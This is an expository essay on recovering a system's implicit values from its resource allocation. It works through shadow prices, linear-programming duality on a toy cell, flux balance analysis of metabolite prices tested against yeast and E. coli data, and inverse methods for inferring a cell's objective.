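# Recovering Implicit Values from How a System Allocates Its Internal Resources

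## Shadow prices and the question of implicit value

A shadow price is the amount by which the best attainable result would improve if one more unit of a limited resource became available. Economists and operations researchers use shadow prices to calculate, for example, what an extra hour on a busy machine is worth to a factory. Biologists compute them for the chemicals inside cells, and also work backwards from the rates of a cell's reactions to the goal those rates would serve best. Together, these calculations suggest a way to find out what a system values from how it divides its resources, without relying on what it reports about itself. Firms and bacteria are familiar cases, while neural networks and AI agents, which ration compute, attention and actions, are newer ones.

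In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, imagines that biologists have a complete physical model of an *E. coli* cell, one that covers every gene, reaction, membrane and motor and correctly predicts every experiment. Biologists already say that the cell takes in information and makes decisions that roughly maximise its fitness in its ancestral environment, so the model should contain a world-model and a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the cell's behaviour tends to raise). The problem is to work out which equations one would solve to extract them. A computational biology professor who had worked with Wentworth replied: "Isn't that, like, the entire problem of biology?"

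Wentworth asks the same question about financial markets, a human brain with every connection mapped, and a trained neural network whose parameters are all known. The title alludes to Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the problems with theories of rational action when the agent is a physical thing, made of parts, inside the world it acts on. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth still saw no good way to work out what a cell is trying to do from its low-level dynamics.

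One commenter on the original post objected that the premise relies too heavily on the word "approximates", which could be stretched until a single neuron counted as a Bayesian reasoner. The objection is fair, and the methods described here do not resolve it. They assume that a system allocates its resources as well as it can, and whether a given cell or network comes close to that has to be measured. They also address only half of the question, the utility function. Recovering the world-model requires other tools.

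### One price per life

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) shows how a person's choices can imply a price that the person would refuse to name. Its example starts with a 2000 psychology experiment on taboo trade-offs. In the scenario, Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Most of the subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

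Yudkowsky then gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a longer list of options. A new dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives. Johnny's transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves 1. Training the nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. Suppose Robert cares only about the number of lives saved and not about money. If he buys the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could do better by buying the machine instead, which would save three people rather than one and leave $900,000 over. If no such swap can improve his allocation, there must be a cut-off price per life below which he accepts every option and above which he refuses every option. In Yudkowsky's illustration the cut-off is $500,000, so an outsider can describe Robert as willing to pay up to $500,000 for a life, whatever he thinks about putting a price on one.

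The inverse of that figure is the budget's shadow price. At a cut-off of $500,000, another million dollars would save about two more people, so the shadow price is two lives per million dollars. A dollar is valued here only for the lives it could have saved elsewhere. The shadow price also depends on the size of the budget. With $200 million and the same list, Robert would get further down it, to options that cost more per life. The cut-off would rise even though Robert's regard for human life had not changed.

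If Robert takes every option below $500,000 a life and refuses every option above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. The cut-off can also fail for large options. A project that saves 100,000 people for $200 million costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert has to refuse it because he cannot afford it. Even when a cut-off fits his choices, Robert may not have a number in his head. He may just swap options until no swap saves more people.

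Yudkowsky presents the hospital argument as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", which connect not wasting resources with maximising some utility function. Critics dispute that broader claim, including in a later post titled *There are no coherence theorems*. The hospital argument does not depend on the outcome of that dispute, because it is not about agents in general. It assumes a known resource, a known goal, and options that are small relative to the budget. If Robert could buy fractions of an option, the problem would be ordinary linear programming.

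### A toy cell

A linear program is the problem of choosing activity levels to maximise one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. In the usual notation, the problem is to maximise c · x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x lists the activity levels, c the weight of each activity in the objective, b the available resources, and A the amount of each resource that one unit of each activity uses. A constraint binds when the allocation reaches its limit, leaving no slack. Relaxing a constraint can improve the objective only if it binds.

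An imaginary cell is enough to show how this works. The cell takes up at most 10 units of sugar. Respiration turns 1 sugar into 4 units of energy, but it needs oxygen, and the oxygen supply caps it at some level K. Fermentation turns 1 sugar into 1 energy and needs no oxygen. Growth uses 1 sugar and 2 energy. The cell can also waste energy, burning it to no effect. Write r, f and g for the rates of respiration, fermentation and growth. The objective is growth alone, so g has weight 1 while r and f have weight 0. The program is to maximise g subject to:

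- sugar: r + f + g ≤ 10
- energy: 2g ≤ 4r + f
- oxygen: r ≤ K

with no rate below zero. (Waste is the reason why the energy line is an inequality and not an equation.)

With respiration capped at 4, the cell has oxygen to spare and does best to ferment nothing, because respiration yields four times as much energy per sugar as fermentation. Each respired sugar powers two units of growth, which use two more sugars. Three sugars therefore produce two units of growth, and ten sugars produce 6.67. The cell respires 3.33 of those ten sugars, which is below the cap.

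If the cap drops to 2, respiration uses 2 sugars and supplies 8 energy. The other 8 sugars go to fermentation and growth, so f = 8 − g, and the energy balance 2g = 8 + f becomes 2g = 16 − g. Growth is then 5.33 and fermentation is 2.67.

### Prices from the dual problem

Every linear program has a companion, the dual problem, whose unknowns are the shadow prices. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* introduces it with a story about a buyout, and the story fits the cell well enough. Somebody offers to buy the cell's whole stock of resources, 10 units of sugar and K units of oxygen capacity, and to pay in units of growth. The buyer sets a price s for sugar, e for energy and o for oxygen capacity. To make the offer acceptable, the buyer must ensure that no activity yields more than its inputs would fetch:

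- growth: s + 2e ≥ 1
- respiration: s + o ≥ 4e
- fermentation: s ≥ e

The buyer chooses nonnegative prices within those limits to minimize the bill, 10s + Ko. Energy is not on the bill because the cell has no stock of it to sell.

An acceptable bill can never come in below an achievable rate of growth. To see why, multiply out the right-hand side of this identity:

10s + Ko − g = s(10 − r − f − g) + e(4r + f − 2g) + o(K − r) + g(s + 2e − 1) + r(s + o − 4e) + f(s − e)

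Every term on the right is a product of two numbers, and the constraints of the two problems keep all those numbers at zero or above, so the left side cannot be negative. The duality theorem shows that the smallest bill and the largest growth are exactly equal. The left side is then zero, so every term on the right must also be zero, since none can be negative.

This result is called complementary slackness. It means that a resource with some left over has a price of zero. It also means that any activity that runs must break even, with its inputs worth exactly as much as its output, and that an activity that would run at a loss stays off. Lehigh University's *IE316 Lecture 12* applies this to a firm, which should make only products whose selling price equals the implicit cost of their ingredients.

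With the cap at 4, oxygen capacity is left over, so its price o is 0. Growth and respiration both run, so both break even: s + 2e = 1 and s = 4e. Substituting gives 6e = 1, so the price of energy is 1/6 and the price of sugar is 2/3. Fermentation stays off because it would turn sugar worth 2/3 into energy worth 1/6, a loss of 1/2 on every unit. At these prices, the 10 units of sugar are worth 10 × 2/3 = 6.67, which equals the growth rate.

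When the cap is 2, fermentation also runs, so s = e. Combined with s + 2e = 1, this makes both shadow prices 1/3. Respiration's inputs also have the same total value as its output, so 1/3 + o = 4/3, and the shadow price of oxygen capacity is 1. The total value of the available resources is 10/3 + 2 = 5.33, which again equals the growth rate.

One can check any of these prices without the dual by adding one unit of the resource and solving again. With the cap at 4, eleven sugars give 7.33 units of growth, 2/3 more than ten. With ten sugars, raising the cap from 2 to 3 increases growth from 5.33 to 6.33. According to the UC San Diego notes, such prices are reliable only for small changes. At a cap of 4, the price of sugar stays at 2/3 until the supply reaches 12 units, when respiration reaches its cap and each further unit of sugar adds only 1/3.

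### The same goal at different prices

| | Oxygen cap 4 | Oxygen cap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| Respiration | 3.33 | 2 |
| Fermentation | 0 | 2.67 |
| Price of sugar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Price of energy | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Price of oxygen capacity | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on growth in the objective | 1 | 1 |

All three shadow prices changed even though the cell's goal stayed the same. The price of sugar halved, the price of energy doubled, and the price of oxygen capacity rose from zero to the highest of the three. Energy's price rose because, once respiration is at its limit, extra energy can come only from fermentation, which uses one sugar per unit of energy, so energy is worth as much as sugar. Someone who took the prices for the cell's values would wrongly conclude that the cell had come to care about oxygen, when oxygen had only run short.

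The change is abrupt. As the cap rises from zero, growth rises one for one with it until the cap reaches 3.33, then stays flat. A lecture on cell models from UC San Diego describes the same pattern in models of real metabolism, where the optimal solution has kinks as conditions vary and the shadow prices switch at each kink. Exactly at the kink, the prices are not unique. With a cap of 3.33, the best allocation is still 6.67 units of growth and no fermentation, but any energy price e between 1/6 and 1/3 satisfies the dual, with sugar priced at 1 − 2e and oxygen capacity at 6e − 1. This is called degeneracy, meaning here that one optimal allocation has many valid sets of prices.

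The toy model is crude, but it resembles serious models of real cells. Many cells run an efficient and an inefficient pathway side by side when they grow fast, and excrete a by-product, such as acetate in *E. coli*, ethanol in yeast or lactate in cancer cells. In *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches*, de Groot, Lischke and colleagues (2019) reviewed the models that explain this "overflow" by growth maximisation and rewrote all those they could find in one standard form, the one used above. With one limiting constraint, the optimum uses only the efficient pathway. A mixture is optimal only if a second constraint also limits growth. One of the models they cover limits glucose uptake to 10.5 and oxygen uptake to 15, which is similar to the toy model.

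The models disagree, however, about what the second constraint is. Some limit oxygen, while others limit the capacity for electron transfer or the free energy a cell can dissipate. In the small network of *Characterizing steady states of genome-scale metabolic networks in continuous cell cultures*, respiration is limited by the large amount of resources its enzymes require. *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies* fixes the total concentration of enzymes. de Groot and colleagues conclude that these models succeed because they have two constraints, regardless of what the constraints represent biologically. This makes it hard to infer prices from an allocation, because reaction rates alone don't determine which resource is scarce. The toy model's price of 1 on oxygen capacity would become a price on protein or membrane area in a rival model that fits the same rates.

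### Two meanings of implicit value

"What does the cell value?" can therefore be a question about prices or about the objective, and the answers differ. The objective is the system's goal. A price measures a resource's instrumental value, which is how much it would contribute to that goal given everything else the system has and can do. The price changes when any of that changes. In the toy cell, oxygen capacity always has weight 0 in the objective, but its price is 0 or 1 depending on conditions.

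In Robert's hospital, the value of a dollar is a shadow price, which falls as the budget grows. Yudkowsky then supposes that Robert values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. If Robert's spending wastes no chance to save someone in either group, an outsider can find a consistent rate of exchange between the groups. That rate is part of Robert's objective, so it would remain five to one even if a larger budget let him save more people of every age.

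A system's values are meaningful only relative to one another. Changing the weight on growth from 1 to 9.2 multiplies every shadow price in the table by 9.2 but doesn't change what the cell does. Prices from two different systems therefore can't be compared until someone fixes a common unit.

### From goal to allocation and back

So far, we have solved the forward problem of finding the best allocation and its prices from a given objective and constraints. Wentworth's question is the inverse problem, where we can measure the allocation but don't know the objective. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the mathematics of finding the objectives, or sometimes the constraints, under which an observed decision would have been optimal. Some methods require a perfect fit. Others allow for noisy measurements and imperfect decisions by penalising the misfit instead.

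For linear programs, the inverse problem is easy to solve. In the forward problem, the rates and prices are both unknown, and the complementary slackness conditions multiply them together. Once the rates are measured, they become constants, and the problem is linear in the unknown weights and prices. As Chan and colleagues recount, Ahuja and Orlin used this in 2001 to show that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program.

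The difficulty, then, is that many objectives can explain the same allocation. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) points out that any allocation on the boundary of what is feasible is optimal for some nonzero objective, so a system with no goal could look like an optimiser if its behaviour happened to reach a limit. When a linear program has a single best allocation, that allocation is a corner of the feasible region. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows that the objective is not identifiable at a corner, meaning that the data do not single it out, because the same corner remains optimal when the weights change slightly. A common remedy is to choose, from all the objectives that fit, the one nearest to a prior guess. The result then depends on the guess, and may depend on it heavily.

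The same structure appears with agents that act over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) treats this as a case of inverse optimisation, because the method searches for the costs the agent would be minimising if its behaviour were optimal.

More observations help if they come from different circumstances. An objective that explains the cell at a cap of 4 must also explain it at a cap of 2, and some candidates will fail. Wentworth's imaginary biologists are better off than someone who can only watch, because they have the full physics. They can lower the oxygen in simulation as often as they like, record how the cell reallocates its sugar each time, and keep only the objectives that fit every run. When a commenter asked whether inverse reinforcement learning already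 addressed this problem, Wentworth replied that it treats the agent as a black box and uses only its outputs.

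## How flux balance analysis prices metabolites, and how the prices compare with measurements

Flux balance analysis (FBA) is a linear program that predicts a cell's reaction rates, or fluxes. It needs a list of the cell's reactions, limits on some of their rates, and an assumed objective, usually growth, but not the kinetics of individual enzymes, which are hard to measure inside a living cell. The solution also gives a shadow price for each metabolite, a small molecule that the reactions make or use up. Biologists can measure many metabolites, so they can check whether the shadow prices correspond to anything in a real cell.

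### From a list of reactions to a linear program

FBA starts by turning the list of reactions into a table of numbers, the stoichiometric matrix S. Each row stands for a metabolite and each column for a reaction. An entry gives the number of units of the metabolite that the reaction makes, with a minus sign if it consumes them. For the toy cell, with sugar intake and the wasting of energy written as reactions of their own, the matrix is:

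| | Intake | Respiration | Fermentation | Growth | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Energy | 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Multiplying S by v, the list of fluxes, gives the rate at which each metabolite accumulates. FBA assumes a steady state in which nothing accumulates, so Sv = 0. This is reasonable if metabolite levels settle much faster than the cell grows. The toy cell's sugar and energy limits become two exact balances, because intake and waste now have their own fluxes.

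Two equations can't determine five fluxes. Real networks also have more reactions than metabolites, so infinitely many patterns of flux satisfy the balances. Bounds on the fluxes, such as the toy cell's limits on sugar and oxygen, narrow the choice. Flux balance analysis then uses the objective to select the best of the remaining patterns.

Real cells have no single growth reaction, so modellers add one. Varma, Boesch and Palsson (1993), in *Biochemical Production Capabilities of Escherichia coli*, defined growth as a reaction that consumes the cell's metabolites in the proportions found in the bacterium. Their model also requires the cell to use ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, for upkeep. Fitting the model to experiments gave a requirement of 23 millimoles of ATP for each gram of new cell material, plus 5.87 millimoles per gram of cells per hour whether or not the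 cell grows.

Shadow prices for metabolites go back to Savinell and Palsson (1992), in *Network Analysis of Intermediary Metabolism using Linear Optimization*. They modelled hybridomas, antibody-producing cells grown in culture. Growth is a natural objective for a bacterium, they argued, but a mammalian cell also does a job for the body and probably has several objectives. They therefore fixed the growth rate at one doubling every 25 hours and tried several objectives in turn. When the model minimised ATP production, the cell consumed mainly amino acids. It switched to glucose and arginine when the model minimised the number of nutrient molecules, and to proline when the model minimised their total mass.

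A fourth objective, minimising production of the electron carrier NADH, made tyrosine the main nutrient. With the tyrosine pathway removed, the modelled cell took up glutamine and secreted alanine, as real hybridomas do. No objective reproduced everything the real cells did. Savinell and Palsson acknowledged that they hadn't proved that a cell optimises anything, and that their model left out gene regulation, transport limits and hormones.

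### Prices for metabolites and reduced costs for reactions

Flux balance analysis prices a metabolite by replacing the zero in its balance with a small number, so that Sv = b, and solving again. A positive entry in b means the metabolite accumulates, and a negative entry means the reactions use more of it than they make, as if the difference were supplied from outside. In the toy cell, an entry of −1 for sugar has the same effect as an eleventh unit of supply, which adds 2/3 to growth when the cap is 4.

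The sign of a published price depends on the paper's convention. *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth* (Reznik, Mehta and Segrè, 2013) defines the price as the change in growth per unit increase in b. Under this definition, a metabolite that limits growth has a negative price, so the price of sugar in the toy cell would be −2/3 instead of 2/3. Software can also flip the sign. Fleming's tutorial for the widely used COBRA Toolbox, *Sensitivity of a flux balance analysis solution with respect to input data*, warns that every dual variable changes sign when a maximisation problem becomes a minimisation problem. The tutorial also has students change b, solve again and compare the result with the price, which would expose a wrong sign.

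Because the balances are equalities, a metabolite can also have a negative price. This happens when the cell has to use resources to get rid of it. In the toy cell, the waste reaction prevents energy from having a negative price.

A reaction's reduced cost is the change in the objective per unit of extra flux forced through the reaction when it sits at its bound. It equals the value of what the reaction makes minus the value of what it consumes, both calculated from the metabolite prices. In the toy cell with a cap of 4, fermentation has a reduced cost of −1/2, so forcing one unit of it lowers growth from 6.67 to 6.17. With the cap at 2, respiration has a reduced cost of 1, which equals the price of oxygen capacity. Savinell and Palsson used reduced costs to find dispensable reactions, and calculated that a cell could lose malic enzyme or glutamate dehydrogenase with little or no effect on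 its growth.

The second part of *Network analysis of intermediary metabolism using linear optimization* applies the same approach to measured fluxes into and out of a hybridoma cell line. Neither the energy needed for maintenance nor the rate of antibody production limited growth.

More recent models also put prices on enzymes and on the cell's total protein budget. In *Sensitivities in protein allocation models reveal distribution of metabolic capacity*, van den Bogaard, Saa and Alter (2024) multiply each limit by its price and divide by the growth rate. By the duality theorem, the resulting shares add up to one. In the toy cell with a cap of 2, sugar accounts for 62.5% of growth and oxygen capacity for 37.5%, while with a cap of 4 sugar accounts for all of it. Multiplying the objective by a constant leaves the shares unchanged, so they don't depend on its unit. They still vary with conditions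 such as the food supply. In a small model by van den Bogaard and colleagues, the limit on nutrient uptake accounts for all growth when food is scarce, the protein budget accounts for all of it when food is plentiful, and both contribute over a narrow range in between.

### Prices as chemical potentials

Warren and Jones (2007), in *Duality, thermodynamics, and the linear programming problem in constraint-based models of metabolism*, noticed that the prices in the dual also obey rules much like those for chemical potentials. A chemical potential is the free energy that one more molecule adds to a mixture, and a reaction can run only in the direction that lowers the total free energy. Similarly, in the dual, the products of a one-way reaction can't be worth more than its ingredients, and the two sides of a reversible reaction must be worth the same. If the prices are read as chemical potentials,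 growth uses up at least a fixed amount of free energy, and the dual problem is to meet that demand while drawing as little free energy as possible from the scarce nutrients.

The analogy fails for reactions that run. A real reaction needs a drop in free energy to drive it, but in the dual, complementary slackness requires the corresponding drop to be zero for any one-way reaction running inside its limits. Warren and Jones state that their quantities differ from ordinary chemical potentials, so nobody could check them by measuring heat or free energy.

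Warren and Jones also computed the prices for a model of the whole metabolism of *E. coli* growing on glucose. The vast majority were positive (using the toy cell's sign convention), and they ranged over several orders of magnitude. Heavier molecules tended to have higher prices because the products of a running reaction are worth as much as its reactants, which makes a complex molecule worth roughly the sum of its parts. Ranking metabolites by price therefore partly ranks them by size, and a high price may mean only that a molecule takes a lot of material to build.

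### How far a price holds

The toy cell's energy price holds only over a range, as does the sugar price, which changes at a supply of 12 units when the cap is 4. If something drains energy from the cell, each lost unit reduces growth by 1/6 of a unit until the drain reaches 4 units. Respiration is then at its cap, so the cell has to ferment, and each further unit lost reduces growth by 1/3 of a unit.

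At the kink, where the cap is exactly 10/3, the prices are degenerate. Solving again with a small surplus and then a small deficit of energy gives the two ends of the range of valid energy prices. A surplus of 0.3 units raises growth from 6.667 to 6.717, or 1/6 per unit, and a deficit of 0.3 lowers it to 6.567, or 1/3 per unit. For sugar, a surplus raises growth by 1/3 per unit and a deficit lowers it by 2/3. No single set of prices gives the right value for a surplus of both, because a sugar price of 1/3 goes with an energy price of 1/3, not the 1/6 found above.

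When several sets of prices are valid, a standard solver reports only one, depending on where it stops. *Phenotype phase plane analysis using interior point methods* (Bell and Palsson) proposes a different kind of algorithm to remove this ambiguity. However, a single set of prices can't describe the effects of both a surplus and a deficit at a kink.

Reznik and colleagues tested for degeneracy by solving the model again. Their solver reported the range over which each price was valid. They discarded prices with almost no range, then shifted each remaining metabolite's balance by a fifth of its range and divided the change in growth by the size of the shift. Every result agreed with the solver's price. However, many of the prices were valid in only one direction, and they tested those only in that direction. At the toy cell's kink, a solver could report an energy price of 1/6 that is valid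 only for a surplus. Their procedure would confirm that price and miss the deficit price of 1/3. Solving for both directions every time would be safer.

Kinks aside, a nutrient's price can never rise as its supply increases, as Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2024) proved in *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law*. Let I be the supplies and y the optimal prices, and let I′ and y′ be their values after the supply of one nutrient increases. The constraints of the dual don't involve the supplies, so both sets of prices are feasible in both situations. Each set minimizes the total value of the supplies in its own situation, so I·y ≤ I·y′ and I′·y′ ≤ I′·y. Adding the two and rearranging gives (I′ − I)·(y′ − y) ≤ 0. Only one supply changed, and it rose, so its price can't have risen.

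The price of a nutrient is also the slope of the curve that relates growth to its supply. The curve must therefore flatten as supply increases, as measured growth curves generally do. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama computed this curve for three kinds of model, which limited the cell's protein, internal volume or membrane area. In each, the price of glucose fell in steps to zero as supply increased.

### Prices and growth limitation in yeast

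The first test by Reznik and colleagues used measurements that Boer and colleagues published in 2010. Boer's group grew yeast in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow and outflow that lets the experimenter set the growth rate. They limited the supply of glucose, nitrogen or phosphate and measured the metabolites inside the cells at several growth rates.

The concentration of a scarce metabolite that growth depends on should rise as cells grow faster, while that of a plentiful one should barely change or may even fall. Boer's group used this pattern to score how strongly each metabolite limited growth. Reznik and colleagues compared these scores with prices from a model of yeast metabolism that maximised growth, using only metabolites that the scores clearly marked as limiting or not limiting. Limiting metabolites have negative prices in their convention, so a good prediction gives a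 negative correlation. They mainly used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Nutrient in short supply | Metabolites with a clear score | Correlation of price with growth limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 12 | −0.74 |
| Phosphate | 17 | −0.66 |
| Glucose | 7 | −0.59 |

The correlation across the three pooled conditions was −0.87. The largest prices occurred under phosphate shortage, where Boer's group had also measured the strongest limitation. Whether a price was zero or negative also helped distinguish limiting metabolites from the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.61 for all compartments of the cell and 0.81 for the cytosol, the fluid that fills most of the cell.

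The glucose result is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.008 suggests. Many metabolites occur in several compartments, and the test counted each compartment separately even though a metabolite's price was mostly the same across them. With seven independent data points, a correlation of −0.59 would give a p-value of about 0.16. The nitrogen and phosphate correlations would still be significant with 12 and 17 points. Reznik and colleagues report that their results held up when they used only the cytosol.

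Some of the agreement may also have been predictable without a linear program. Nearly all the limiting metabolites under nitrogen shortage were amino acids, which contain nitrogen, so someone who knew only which nutrient was scarce might have guessed many of them. Under glucose shortage, the main exception to the agreement was glutamate, an amino acid that the model wrongly priced as limiting. Boer's group suggested that cells very short of carbon may have more nitrogen than they can use.

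### Steady metabolites in *E. coli*

The second test examined how metabolite levels change over time. Earlier experiments had found that a pulse of glucose could raise the growth rate of hungry *E. coli* 3.7-fold in less than a minute. Reznik and colleagues reasoned that if growth responds that fast, uncontrolled swings in a limiting metabolite would disrupt it, so the cell should keep such metabolites steady.

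One study took published measurements of about 70 metabolites over the 30 minutes after a sudden change in nutrients, and calculated how much each one varied relative to its average. The correlation between price and variation was 0.21 for glucose starvation, 0.23 for a switch to succinate, 0.26 for a sudden supply of nitrogen, 0.32 for a switch to glycerol and 0.37 for a switch to acetate. The correlations are positive, as expected, because metabolites with less negative prices tended to vary more. But they are weak, and even the largest means that the two rankings share only about 14% of their variance.

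The exceptions suggest that the prices leave out the roles metabolites play in regulation and signalling. Fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, an intermediate in the breakdown of sugar, had a clearly negative price after the switches to acetate and glycerol, so its concentration should have stayed steady, but it fell 15- to 30-fold when glucose disappeared. The fall slows an enzyme that uses up another intermediate, PEP. PEP then accumulates, which lets the cell take up glucose quickly when it returns. Cyclic AMP, another exception, is a signalling molecule, so its concentration has to change to carry information, but FBA models molecules only as material.

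Reznik and colleagues also studied two mutants of *E. coli*, each missing one of the cell's two routes for turning ammonium into glutamate. One lacked the enzyme GDH and the other lacked GOGAT. When extra nitrogen arrived, glutamine rose sharply and then fell in normal cells, but it hardly changed in cells without GOGAT. In the model, the price of glutamine fell from 0 to −0.08 in both mutants, which implies that glutamine should vary less in both. The measured variation did fall, from 0.85 in normal cells to 0.78 without GDH and 0.32 without GOGAT. The price therefore predicted the direction of the change, but not that the change would be much larger without GOGAT. The mutants did differ elsewhere in the model, where removing GOGAT made 22 metabolites much more limiting and removing GDH made none substantially so.

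### Prices under a different objective

The last test replaced growth with an objective that nobody would attribute to a cell. Some models use gene-activity data to penalize flux through reactions whose genes are barely active, then find the fluxes with the smallest total penalty. Reznik and colleagues applied one such method, called TEAM, to yeast going through a regular metabolic cycle. They required the model to secrete some acetate, as the real yeast did, because otherwise shutting down every reaction would reduce the penalty to zero.

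A metabolite's price in this model is the change in the total penalty when its balance departs from zero. If letting a metabolite run down in the model would lower the penalty, the metabolite may have been running down in the actual experiment. Of the 63 metabolites with a nonzero price, 55 changed in the predicted direction, and several of the other eight were amino acids. The gene activity and metabolite data came from different experiments, with cycles of roughly 12 and 8 hours, so the researchers had to align them by the oxygen level in the culture.

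This success shows that prices can be useful even when the objective isn't a goal of the cell. The penalty measures the disagreement between a model and some data, and yeast doesn't act to reduce it. In the growth tests, Reznik and colleagues also chose the objective themselves, then tested whether its prices predicted something else about the cell. The agreement supports growth as a working assumption, together with the reaction network and the nutrient limits. But another objective might produce similar prices, and biologists have reasons to doubt that cells always maximise growth. Recovering the goal requires comparing objectives against the data, as inverse FBA does with measured fluxes.

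### Later tests

Most later work has used metabolite prices without testing them against measurements. *Metabolic modeling links gut microbiota to metabolic markers of Parkinson’s disease* (2025) and *Personalized whole-body modeling links gut microbiota to metabolic perturbations in Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) use the prices to find gut microbes that may influence the chemicals in a patient's blood. The models tie each microbe's reactions to its growth, so any species that makes a metabolite in the relevant pathway gets a nonzero price. The price identifies a possible contributor within the model. The Parkinson's study compared its predicted changes in the blood with earlier studies, which tests the fluxes but not the prices.

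Prices can also differ between plausible models of the same organism. *Network analysis of toxin production in Clostridioides difficile identifies key metabolic dependencies* (2023) therefore computes them across a set of models and reports the median and range. It counts metabolites with stable prices separately from those whose prices vary widely. This avoids relying on one model, but all the models could still share a mistake.

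*Evolutionary Systems Biology of Amino Acid Biosynthetic Cost in Yeast* (2010) uses FBA to calculate an amino acid's cost, meaning how much extra nutrient a yeast cell needs when its proteins contain slightly more of that amino acid. These costs had a small but measurable relationship with how much of each protein the cell makes. Amino acids with higher costs also tended to have changed more slowly over evolutionary time. If selection does economise on costly amino acids, these costs have had a real but small effect on yeast.

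Growth curves allow a more direct test. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama point out that a biologist can change the supply of a second nutrient and see which part of the growth curve for the first one moves. The second nutrient limits growth in that part of the curve. Experiments with nitrogen-limited chemostats agreed qualitatively with their predictions, though they say that a thorough test needs more experiments. A curve that bends the wrong way would indicate that something besides well-allocated resources, such as a toxic nutrient, affects growth.

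Zampieri, Enke and colleagues (2017), in *Metabolic constraints on the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, used prices without assuming that the cells were maximising growth. They let *E. coli* evolve resistance to three antibiotics, with either glucose or acetate as food, then measured the metabolites in 190 of the evolved populations while they grew without the drug. Resistance might have given the cells new, unknown objectives, so the researchers tried each reaction in the model as the objective. For each one, they used the prices to find which metabolites would limit it, then checked whether those metabolites were unusually common among the ones that had changed during evolution.

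In the populations that had evolved on glucose with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, this search identified sugar transport and oxygen uptake, among other reactions. Measurements then showed that these cells took up more glucose, secreted more acetate and used less oxygen relative to the glucose they consumed, so they had shifted from respiration towards fermentation. In the populations that had evolved on glucose with ampicillin, the search identified the recycling of cell-wall fragments. Fosfomycin, a drug that interferes with this recycling and with cell-wall construction, was two to eight times more effective against these populations. It was not more effective against ampicillin-resistant populations that had evolved on acetate, and the search had not identified recycling in them.

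These experiments tested the method on properties that it hadn't used as input, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across metabolites. They also come closer to the inverse problem than the work of Reznik and colleagues, because they start from the cells' behaviour and work back to its possible purpose. But the search assumes that a changed metabolite reflects a change in the reactions it limits. It also produces a list of reactions without weights, so it doesn't show how much of one the cell would give up to get more of another.

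## Working back from measured fluxes to the cell's objective

Zampieri and colleagues identified reactions that their resistant bacteria might have come to favour, but did not find weights for them. Inverse flux balance analysis searches for weights that would make the measured fluxes optimal or nearly optimal. To measure fluxes, biologists usually feed cells nutrients containing carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and infer the reaction rates from where the carbon-13 ends up.

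### The first methods

Burgard and Maranas introduced ObjFind in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* (2003). The method searches for weights, adding up to one, that bring the model's predicted fluxes as close as possible to the measured ones. They applied it to *E. coli* grown with and without oxygen. The two sets of fluxes were quite different, but the weights were very similar. Growth had the largest weight in both conditions, 9 times the next largest with oxygen and 15 times without. A goal that stays the same while conditions change would produce this pattern.

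Knorr, Jain and Srivastava (2007), in *Bayesian-based selection of metabolic objective functions*, calculated how probable each of five candidate objectives was, given the fluxes of *E. coli* growing on succinate. The candidates were maximal growth, maximal ATP production, minimal ATP production, minimal nutrient uptake and minimal production of redox potential, which concerns the molecules that carry electrons around the cell. Minimal redox potential was the most probable, although assuming maximal growth better predicted how much acetate the cells made. Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025), in their review *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, point out that someone has to supply the candidates and that the method can't find a mixture of objectives because it tests them one at a time.

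Both methods work with objectives that a modeller can already write down. Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, wanted to find objectives that nobody had thought of. Their method, BOSS, adds an unknown reaction to the network, maximises the flux through it, and adjusts the reaction's ingredients until the predicted fluxes match the measured ones. They tested BOSS by deleting the growth reaction from a 62-reaction model of yeast, and it rebuilt the reaction almost perfectly.

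Mass balance largely determines the result of that test. Suppose we delete the growth reaction from the toy cell with the oxygen cap at 2 and keep the other fluxes. Respiration and fermentation use 4.67 of the 10 sugars taken in, which leaves 5.33 sugars and 10.67 units of energy unaccounted for. The missing reaction must therefore use two units of energy per sugar, whatever the cell's goal is.

In a second test, Gianchandani and colleagues left growth in the network, withheld one measured flux at a time, and compared the reaction that BOSS built with the one whose flux was missing. The error was 0.0004 for growth and 42 for the next best match, the reaction for ATP used in upkeep. Mass balance gives growth no obvious advantage here, so this result is better evidence than the first test that yeast fluxes are close to the best for growth.

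They also added noise to the fluxes. Up to about 15% noise, the average error stayed below 1,000, compared with about 20,000 for random fluxes, and they concluded that BOSS tolerates noise reasonably well. But in their earlier test, a reaction with no ingredients at all had an error of 655, so an error of several hundred can mean that BOSS has recovered very little.

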